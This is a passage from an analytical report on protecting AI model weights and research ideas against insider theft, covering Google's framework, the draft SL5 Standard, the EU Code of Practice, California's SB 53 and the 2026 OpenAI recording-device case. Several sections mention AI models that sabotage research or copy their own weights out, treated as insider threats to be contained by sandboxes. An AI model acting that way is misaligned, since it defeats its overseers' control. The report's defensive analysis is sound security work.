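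This makes the recommendation difficult for outsiders to check. An auditor could check RAND's measures one by one, but to tell whether Google has met a goal, they would have to judge how likely a determined insider is to succeed, using information that Google has good reasons to keep secret.

### Google's case for a low level on weapons

For models that could help with weapons, Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging because some of the threats are hard to defend against. It argues against a higher security level because the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of OC3 groups".

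This is plausible for outside groups, since a few amateurs planning a chemical attack would usually have far less skill and money than an OC3 crime syndicate. But OC3 also includes insiders, so a Google engineer with permission to read the weights could be an OC3 threat even with very little money.

Google's argument also holds only if the people who steal the model are the people who would use it. One employee could publish the weights for many others to use, which is also a problem for Anthropic's similar argument about its own staff. Google could reply that hardly any engineers would want to put a dangerous model in amateurs' hands. That would be a better argument than the one about resources, but it wouldn't cover an engineer who sells the weights without caring where they end up.

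Google's explanations have also lagged behind its recommendations. Version 2.0 discussed only "low-resourced" attackers. Version 3.0 extended the weapons CCL to attackers with medium resources, who are closer to OC3, but kept level 2. Version 3.1 raised the level to 2+ with almost the same explanation as before. Google has therefore argued for stopping below level 3 without justifying how much insider protection a weapons-capable model needs.

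### The cost to innovation

For the other CCLs, Google weighs the harm from a theft against the burden stronger security would place on innovation. It considers higher security levels "likely not warranted" for a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It thinks well-resourced states might want such a model, but that defenders could automate their work too and society could adapt. It expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and people to develop social defences against it.

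Google is willing to accept more burdensome security for models that improve AI, because someone who stole one could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern the technology. For a model that accelerates research, Google recommends level 3 but no higher. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. For a model that automates research, it considers exceptional security justified despite the burden.

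The point about workflows applies more to hackers than to insiders. A hacker who steals only the weights lacks the surrounding tools, but an engineer who helped build those tools could take the weights to a new employer and rebuild much of the system from memory.

Google doesn't estimate what any level would cost, so readers can't check how it weighed the tradeoff. Its examples for level 2+ still fit its concern about innovation. Insider risk teams and round-the-clock monitoring cost money, but they interrupt researchers much less than requiring a second approval for every use of the weights.

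### Whether one company's security is worth much

Google presents its levels as the minimum that all frontier developers should apply. In version 3.1, it says the recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them, and "of limited social utility" otherwise. It specifically says that the whole field must take on the level 4 commitment. Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem when it announced version 2.0.

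The reasoning is sound for attackers who can choose their target. If Google makes its model very hard to steal and a rival has an equally capable model with weak security, a criminal group can steal the rival's model instead. Google's spending on security would then do little to keep the group from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

Unlike hackers, insiders can't easily choose which company to steal from. An angry engineer at Google can steal Google's model but not easily a competitor's, so controls on that engineer reduce the chance of a leak even if no other company adopts them. Those controls would lose most of their value only if a comparable model were already freely available. A recruiter working for a state falls between insiders and hackers, because they can approach staff at several companies and pick the one where an insider can do the most. The need for collective action is therefore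 a weaker reason to delay insider protections than to delay defences against hackers.

### When Google may accept less

Under version 3.1, Google can develop or deploy a model that has reached a CCL if the weights have the recommended level of security "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", though deployment has further conditions. Google says a lower level might be adequate, for example, if the protections already in place match or exceed those on other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

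Version 3.0 introduced the comparison with other models' security. Version 2.0 had a more demanding test, based on evidence of harm. Google said it might change a recommendation if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The newer test can be met because of other developers' security practices.

Other developers' practices may set a low standard for protection against insiders. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required no demonstrated protection against engineers with access to the systems that process weights. If that was typical of the industry, Google could judge its own security adequate even if it could not stop such an engineer. Two companies whose policies allow this comparison could each use the other's weak protections to justify their own.

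Google would also struggle to make the comparison accurately. Anthropic doesn't publish figures for its output limits, for example, and developers have good reasons to hide how they monitor staff. A company could learn something from private discussions with its competitors, but outsiders couldn't check its conclusion.

The clause makes sense when another company has openly released an equally capable model, since strict controls on Google's engineers would then prevent little harm. But Google's wording is too broad, because it also covers a model that is closed, poorly protected and not yet stolen.

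It is also unclear who at Google makes the decision. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. In version 3.1, Google says it has clear responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't name the bodies. The GovAI researcher calls this section thin because it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and notes that the framework has little external accountability.

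### Misuse by staff who leave the weights in place

In version 3.1, Google discusses insider misuse separately from theft. It says baseline controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", effectively address the misuse risk for its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, and it sees no need for additional measures at this stage.

The statement, which appears in the framework's section on deployment, concerns employees who misuse a model on Google's own systems, for instance by asking an internal version with fewer safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Google requires its deployment measures against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, so it needs another way to address misuse by its own staff. Google isn't claiming that baseline controls are enough to stop employees from stealing weights, and Level 2+ implies that they aren't.

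Version 1.0 of Google's framework proposed more protection against internal misuse, including a deployment level with automated monitoring and logging of large internal deployments. Google hasn't published the assessment behind its newer view that baseline controls are sufficient. Misuse is probably easier to contain than theft, because Google can log what an employee asks and close the account. But an employee who can use the model without safeguards may not need to steal it to cause serious harm.

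It is also unclear how much level 2+ changed in practice. Google gives background checks as an example of a measure beyond SL2, and the statement lists them among its baseline controls. Both descriptions can be correct, since RAND doesn't require background checks until SL3. But if Google already ran these checks before April 2026, at least part of the new level describes existing practice.

### Later versions and recent models

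*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for models that could cause significant but not severe harm, one for weapons and one for models that could evade basic oversight. Google recommends no security level for either and asks only whether security is adequate, so a model could reach the lower weapons threshold without Google recommending level 2+.

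The framework requires no particular security level for a model that reaches none of these thresholds, though Google says it protects such models too. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, so the cyber recommendation of level 2+ didn't yet apply.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On that finding, Gemini 4 Argon had not reached the CCL for accelerating research, so Google's framework did not yet recommend security level 3 for its weights.

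## Two 2026 extensions of RAND's scheme: the SL5 Standard and the report on algorithmic insights

Google recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, addresses a similar model but aims one level higher, to defend against the strongest attacker in RAND's scheme. The other 2026 document, the report on algorithmic insights, keeps all five attacker tiers but changes the target of theft from model weights to research ideas. Both documents change the place of insiders in the scheme, for different reasons.

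### The SL5 Standard and its attacker

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, according to the talk *Security*, and its technical side alone now has 100 members from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, as well as a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that they don't imply endorsement.

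The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the goal covers insider, cyber, physical and supply chain security. MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart mentors, reports that her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with developers.

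The attacker is RAND's OC5, with the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The main case is a developer close to fully automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company gets a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access. This makes strict isolation more practical, because a model that does research for its owner can run on a network with no outside connection, while a public chatbot has to send huge amounts of text to customers.

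The draft lists insider threats alongside supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side-channel attacks (which read secrets from stray signals) and inputs designed to subvert AI systems, without ranking them. That is reasonable for an OC5 attacker, since RAND's 2024 experts gave every human intelligence vector the top score at that level. But the draft doesn't distinguish between rogue, recruited and placed insiders, although its controls work better against some of these than others.

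The draft SL5 Standard adds another kind of insider, a misaligned or compromised AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft calls this "a distinct form of insider threat", but version 0.1 has no measures specific to it because the authors expect defences against states to address much of the same risk.

### Vetting that the authors don't fully trust

Every job at the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to the protected models and to security-critical systems.

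| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | More depth than levels 1 and 2 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person rules |
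| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special protocols, restrictions after leaving the company |

The questionnaire is modeled on the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in, but the company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting "inherently limited" and say companies may need government help. The first open question they list is whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

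The draft also requires custodians to be rescreened only every 13 months, whereas RAND wanted extensive screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower. The draft partly makes up for this with continuous monitoring, which can trigger a new screening at any time.

The draft therefore relies on rules that still work when vetting fails. Sensitive operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and even level 4 staff need an escort there. These rules are a strong defence against one spy but a weaker one against two, and an attacker with $1 billion could afford to place or recruit a second. The US government control that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

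The draft SL5 Standard pays less attention to coerced insiders. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes counterintelligence support and personal protection for key staff, but the draft requires neither. That may be because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and a company can hire guards quickly.

### Protected rooms and isolated networks

Staff can reach the SL5 network only from "Red Zones", which follow US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and no windows unless safety rules require them. Interlocking doors stop people from following a colleague in. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone, which makes it harder for an employee to photograph a screen or for an outsider to listen in.

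The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies each room. The authors ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is fair, especially if the company's leaders are themselves giving an outsider access.

The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected models and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Engineers can't type commands inside an enclave, so they can't try out ways of copying the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave, which restricts a rogue engineer and a remote intruder equally. Less trusted code, including experiments that the AI models write, runs in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

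Each enclave must stay in one building, and any transfer over the limit must travel on encrypted disks. This closes a route for hackers but means that couriers have to carry the disks. A dishonest courier would still need the key to read them, and the draft particularly emphasizes two-person approval for work involving keys. The draft acknowledges that the rule may also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

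This first version of the SL5 Standard is far more definite about facilities and hardware than about personnel, and it omits most of the controls that SL5 would need. Later work is meant to add them by building on the US Defense Department's rules for secret cloud systems. The draft doesn't set the bandwidth limits, and it leaves detailed vetting and monitoring procedures to a separate document. It also leaves open how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard and whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in Illinois and California. The last gap is serious because the draft gives San Francisco as an example of where a developer might have an office on the SL5 network.

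### When the target is an idea

The second document concerns "algorithmic insights", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as new techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better model design, a cheaper way to train, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. The definition excludes weights, raw data and methods that are already public. As such ideas accumulated, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

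The report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and describes six as new. Two are forms of human intelligence gathering. One is the former employee, who leaves knowing the company's methods and may not realise that some are secret. The other is elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly technical conversation until a researcher reveals confidential information. Vetting for loyalty would not help here, because the researcher has taken no bribe and may never realise they revealed anything.

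The report makes other changes without explaining them. It lists seduction as a separate vector and omits access that company leaders approve, which was one of RAND's five human intelligence vectors in 2024. It still has no clear place for a current employee who steals alone. A footnote says that insider threats have their own category, but none of the nine has that name. The nearest matches are the removal of devices and the former employee. For the former employee, the report cites a 2025 US indictment of a man accused of uploading a technology company's proprietary information and leaving to start his own firm.

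AI tools can leak ideas too. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another team who has no permission to see it.

### Ratings without published scores

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that experts scored every vector for every attacker tier, and they refer readers to an appendix for the results. That appendix covers a different topic, and the report contains no table of scores. Readers therefore can't compare the scores for bribery and zero-days, as they can with RAND's 2024 table.

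The report describes human intelligence threats and other risks that don't involve hacking as highly feasible for all five tiers. In 2024, the human intelligence category had the lowest possible score for the two weakest tiers. The more detailed findings support a narrower claim, because former employees are the only human intelligence vector among the report's examples of attacks feasible even for amateurs. The other examples are exposed passwords, faulty configuration, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers, most of which an attacker can exploit remotely. The report doesn't suggest that an amateur with $1,000 could now bribe an engineer or plant a spy.

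The experts consistently named human intelligence as the highest priority. They were not really ranking people above hacking, though, because the remote attacks on that list work mainly because of mistakes by the defender's staff.

It is also unclear what the scores measured. One chapter says experts used a scale from 1 to 5. Another says they gave yes-or-no answers, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. In that case, a high score would mean that most experts thought an attack feasible, not that it had a high chance of success.

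The choice of experts may explain part of the new emphasis. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, compared with two insider specialists among RAND's 32 experts in 2024. But the change of target is a good reason for the emphasis by itself, because people can reveal an idea in conversation but not a terabyte of weights.

### Insider measures from the first level

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the five attacker tiers. Each ISL includes RAND's measures for protecting weights at the same level, so the table shows only the main additions that concern staff.

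| Level | Measures against leaks by staff |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| ISL2 | Exit procedures for leavers, security training, sharing only with teams that need to know |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, software that flags unusual behaviour, spot checks, formal compartments |
| ISL4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, reporting of relationships, travel limits, review of publications, searches on leaving |
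| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, no one in two top compartments, possibly housing on site |

Some staff measures thus begin at ISL1, although the definitions don't mention insiders as attackers until ISL3. This makes sense for ideas, because an honest employee who talks too freely is a danger whatever the attacker's budget, and training and exit interviews are cheap. A full insider threat programme still begins only at ISL3, as it does for weights.

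The ISL4 measures are aimed at deliberate insiders, who are much harder to catch. Staff in powerful roles must take holidays, so that whoever covers for them may notice misuse. The company can also give different people slightly different versions of a secret training recipe. If one version turns up elsewhere, the company can tell who received it, but only after the leak has happened.

Planted spies remain difficult to detect even then. The main defence at ISL4 is to limit any spy who gets hired to one area of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL5's use of cleared staff a more direct but still imperfect defence.

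### Why an output limit can't hold an idea

An output limit works only if the stolen object is much bigger than the data that legitimate work sends out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that developers need other controls where it doesn't hold.

Limiting the rate of outbound data does little to protect ideas. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a compressed model would take 71 years to leave, but a 2,000-word description of a training method, at about 12 kilobytes, would take under two minutes. To make the description take a year, the developer would have to cut the limit to between one and two characters an hour, and nobody could work. Even a training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, comes to only 2 megabytes and would take five hours.

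Algorithmic insights often leak without crossing the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to capture sensitive information just by looking and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

Other controls on weights are less effective for algorithmic insights for the same reason. Researchers can use a model without being able to read its weights, but they have to understand a training method to develop it. A two-person rule can control who opens a document, but it can't stop a reader from later describing the contents to someone else. An engineer who resigns still knows the company's methods after their account is closed.

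The report's main answer is compartmentalization, which means dividing ideas among groups so that few people know them all. In its running example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret recipe responds to different data. At ISL3, the recipe's owners send her a summary that answers the question and leaves out the recipe.

Compartments reduce how much a company loses to leakers but do very little to reduce the chance of a leak. In Nevo's illustration, a company with 50 employees has a 64 percent chance of having at least one leaker. If all 50 know everything, one leaker could give away everything. If the company instead splits its secrets among five groups of ten, the chance of some leak is still 64 percent, but the chance that every group contains a leaker is about 0.02 percent.

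That is less reassuring if one idea is worth more than all the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Compartments can also hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

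### How the attacker and the asset move the insider

For weights, insiders matter more as the attacker gets stronger. An amateur who wins over an engineer gains little, because the engineer still has to get a huge file past the company's defences. A state can pay for the remaining steps or find a second insider. By OC5 there is little point in asking whether people or networks are the weaker route, and the SL5 draft focuses on ensuring that no one can act alone.

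An indiscreet engineer can give away an algorithmic insight in one conversation. Stealing an insight therefore takes much less skill and money than stealing model weights, so insiders matter even when the attacker is weak. A weak attacker may be unable to use the insight but might sell it to someone who can.

A developer can reasonably choose different levels for the two assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that pursues SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Such a company would try to stop a spy from copying the model but would not claim to stop the same spy from learning how to build the next one. This choice is easier to justify for ideas that competitors will discover within months than for ideas that might stay secret for years.

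The SL5 draft shows how hard it is to separate protecting models from protecting research. It lists AI research among the assets it protects, but its hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to protect the models. For research, the draft relies on isolated networks, guarded rooms, monitoring and signed agreements, but staff still remember the ideas when they leave work. The measures that address this directly are those at ISL5, such as travel restrictions and on-site housing. In the insights report, experts largely agreed that measures at the higher levels would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

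## Insiders in the EU Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law

In 2025 the European Union and California brought the protection of model weights under the law. Anthropic and Google, by contrast, can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they choose, and RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are not binding. The EU Code of Practice and California's law both mention insiders alongside outside attackers, but they do not rank the two or assign either to a security level.

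### The EU Code's legal force

The EU's AI Act requires companies to give the most capable general-purpose models adequate cybersecurity protection. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet this and other duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the security duties in a chapter published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

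The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, which is mandatory. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company complies, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

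The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). As of early December 2026, four months after gaining these powers, it does not appear to have announced a case about the protection of model weights.

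### A goal that must include insiders

Each signatory to the Code must "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" its security is meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code introduces this list with the word "including", which marks a minimum under its glossary, so a signatory can add other attackers but can't leave out insiders.

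The Code's glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations by those with access to an organisation's sensitive resources, and also includes accidental leaks. Samwald and colleagues give as examples senior management, "a senior member of the organisation's research team", other disgruntled employees, and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. They don't mention recruited insiders, but the definition covers a bribed engineer who uses their access for a hostile operation. The Code also counts a model that copies its own weights out as an insider threat, and calls for sandboxes around models to prevent this.

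This definition is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which in 2025 left out every employee with access to the systems that process weights. A signatory could hardly copy that exclusion into its security goal, because the glossary names a senior researcher as a typical insider. The definition also applies regardless of who employs the person, so a technician at a cloud provider counts if they have access to the developer's sensitive resources. On this point it is clearer than the policy Habryka and Karnofsky argued about.

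The glossary describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with no existing access to the target, who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation. This description and the examples of insiders are very close to RAND's OC3 tier, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars.

The definition gives no such figures for insiders. A developer can test its defences against outsiders by hiring ten professionals for several months, but the Code doesn't specify how many employees might be working together. So a company that can stop one dishonest engineer and a company that can stop three could both claim to meet the same goal. Senior managers are even harder to stop, since they may be able to overrule the people who run the defences.

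None of these duties applies to a model less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for insider threats, because an engineer who leaks such a model does little extra harm. It is narrower than Google's clause, which lets Google justify lower security by pointing to a competitor's closed and poorly protected model.

### The measures on the list

The Code sets a default measure for each security objective. A signatory that does not use the measure must meet the objective another way and justify the substitute to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The table lists the measures that affect staff most directly.

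| Objective | Default measure |
|---|---|
| Stop insiders from getting access through a job | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights or to the systems that control access |
| Make staff aware of the risk | Training on how to recognise and report insider threats |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts | A limit on how many people can reach the weights through interfaces without extra protection |
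| Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit permission for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
| Prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage | Access controls, with an alert if someone makes such a copy |
| Reduce the risk of exfiltration | Hardened interfaces, for example with output rate limits |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
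| Confirm that insider defences work | Periodic tests of employees' integrity |

The background checks mainly target placed insiders. Training, integrity tests or the technical limits would have to catch employees whom an outside party recruits after they are hired. RAND recommends integrity tests only at SL4 and above, so the Code is stricter than RAND's SL3 on this point.

The Code's list omits multi-party authorization, which RAND asks for at SL3 and Anthropic already uses. Under the Code, a company can limit direct access to a small group and still let each member copy a model alone. The security team would then learn of the copy from an alert, perhaps too late to stop it from leaving the company.

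The limit on direct access also has no number, whereas RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. A cap of 200 people would count as a limit, although under Nevo's illustrative figures there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one of them was a thief. The AI Office would have to decide whether 200 was "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk.

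The Code also leaves testing partly up to the company. It calls for frequent simulated attacks, but for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. A large developer will rarely consider its expertise inadequate, and its security staff may be among the insiders it needs to guard against.

### How SL3 disappeared from the text

Earlier drafts tied the Code directly to RAND. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required signatories to resist well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters wrote that they believed this level was appropriate and expected feedback on it.

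Some respondents found the measures too prescriptive. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) therefore replaced the benchmark with "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and turned the specific measures into examples. The final text sets no required level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company might compare its security with.

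| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for insiders | RAND's SL3 benchmark | RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent | A goal the company writes, which must cover insiders |
| Background checks and training | Required | Examples | Required, unless a substitute achieves the same objective |
| Limit on people with direct access | Required | Not listed | Required, unless a substitute achieves the same objective |
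| Integrity tests | Not listed | Not listed | Required, unless a substitute achieves the same objective |
| Attacks by states | SL4 or above encouraged | At least SL4 or an equivalent, if the company foresees such attacks | Covered if the company expects them |
| What the measures protect | Weights and related assets, such as algorithmic insights | Weights and related assets, including training code | Mainly weights |

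The main thing lost in the final Code is an outside standard for how well the defences must work, such as SL3's goal of stopping even a senior researcher. Signatories must reduce the risk of theft to an acceptable level, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. Two companies could run identical background checks and have very different chances of stopping that researcher.

Insiders can take ideas as well as weights, since an employee can leave with a training method in their head. The second and third drafts of the Code would have required some protection against this, but the measures in the final version are almost all about weights.

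The final Code also strengthened insider protection in one respect. Under the third draft, a company could have skipped background checks if it could argue that it met SL3 without them. Under the final Code, it must run the checks or explain what it does instead. The AI Office can therefore ask about a specific measure, and it is much easier to find out whether a company vets its engineers than whether a spy would succeed.

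The drafters' statement on the final chapter mentions difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but not the removal of SL3. One plausible reason for the removal is that tying a legal text to RAND's levels would have made it depend on an American research organisation's report, which was not written as a compliance standard.

Some guidance on how to follow the Code still uses SL3. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies based on the Code's third draft, and summarized that draft's security rule as requiring "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The version updated for the final Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), drops that phrase from the summary but still suggests SL3 for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks, help amateurs build chemical or biological weapons, or do substantial AI research. METR notes that the Code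 doesn't prescribe these choices.

### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and regulates mainly by disclosure. Its main duties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks.

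One of the ten required topics is how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because "unauthorized" describes the act rather than the person, the clause clearly covers an engineer who has permission to read the weights but takes them home without permission. It also covers an employee who tampers with a model without stealing it. It is less certain that Google's references to "unauthorized actors" cover the engineer.

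The clause sets no minimum. A developer that described only background checks, or explained that it doesn't try to stop engineers with access, could still argue that it had described its approach. A developer can also redact details to protect its security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

Anthropic responded to California's law with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights, tests models and handles incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to give such details. Anthropic says much of the document reflects practices it had followed for years, so the law's main effect on the company may be to make existing promises enforceable.

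Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, including Security Level 2+, which names insider threats. If Google relies on this framework under SB 53, California could in principle hold the company to those levels. But there would be little to enforce, because Google lists measures that a level "may include" and reserves the right to judge lower security adequate.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance and allows civil penalties, which should discourage developers from advertising insider controls they don't have. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, since a developer that commits to two-person approval can break the law by allowing an exception, a risk that is much lower if it promises only "appropriate controls".

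California's law requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, including changes that narrow its promises. Anthropic's 2025 footnote on insiders would probably have met this requirement, because Anthropic published its reasons along with the new wording. The law would have required Anthropic to disclose the change but wouldn't have prevented it.

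A developer must report the exfiltration of weights to California's Office of Emergency Services only if it results in death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. An employee could therefore sell a model to a competitor without triggering a report. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious breach involving exfiltration within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The Code describes exfiltration as an act by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor", which is a poor fit for an engineer with permission to read the weights, but it also requires its terms to be interpreted in light of their purpose.

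### Whether naming insiders without a level demands more

The EU Code requires more than Google's framework does for a frontier model that has reached none of Google's capability thresholds, since Google's framework recommends no particular security level for such a model. The Code's insider measures apply to every general-purpose model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, unless a more capable model is free to download. They also apply throughout development, so a company can't wait to adopt them until tests show that a finished model is dangerous.

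The Code covers the engineers whom Anthropic's ASL-3 excluded, but none of its listed measures would hinder an engineer acting alone as directly as the two-party control Anthropic already had. A company could meet the Code's broader goal with weaker controls than Anthropic's if the AI Office accepted them.

The Code still makes some use of levels. Each signatory must divide its risks into tiers and describe the security it would need at each one, and it may phase in measures as its models become more capable. A developer could reserve its strictest insider controls for a tier that its models haven't reached. Its framework would then have levels much like Google's, except that the AI Office would receive an unredacted copy and could ask why the controls start so late.

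Leaving insiders and hackers unranked is reasonable in a legal text, because RAND's experts disagreed widely about human intelligence attacks and their scores varied with the attacker. But without a ranking, the AI Office has little basis for objecting to how a company divides its security budget. A signatory could spend nearly all of that budget on stopping hackers, run the listed checks on its staff, and argue that it had covered both threats.

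## The OpenAI recording case and the reported security ratings of two labs

By signing the EU Code in 2025, OpenAI committed to a security goal that covers insiders. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

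### The allegations against Alfozan

OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) attributes the discovery to a routine sweep by OpenAI's counter-surveillance team. It also says the company found the device with its own AI models, but OpenAI said only that the models helped it understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it.

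OpenAI believes someone installed the recorder on about 28 September. The room had no camera then, so no footage from inside shows who did it. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him going in and looking behind the television on 5 October. OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, although a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes this as footage of him planting it. Prosecutors say that on 5 October he also left a bag in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder inside.

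Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's press release and news reports, describes the most specific evidence, which comes from a chatbot account that prosecutors associate with Alfozan's wife. From 24 September, someone using the account allegedly asked how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. On 27 and 28 September, before OpenAI had found anything, the user allegedly asked about details of this particular device, including its MAC address (a number that identifies a piece of hardware on a network). Few people other than the device's owner would have known that number. Prosecutors still have to show who was typing, and they point to several identifiers that the account shared with Alfozan's own account.

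Prosecutors don't explain in the complaint what Alfozan meant to do with the recordings, and the device's contents were encrypted. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments. FBI Director Kash Patel said the aim was to capture conversations about the company's "super intelligence technology".

OpenAI fired him and said it then had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked the public to withhold judgment.

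### The disputed link to Saudi Arabia

The Justice Department's first press release did not allege that any government was involved. Prosecutors raised Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia later, when they argued that he would flee if released. They alleged that he often exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relies on WIRED's account of the court filing, adds that the Saudi consulate offered to help fund his release. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

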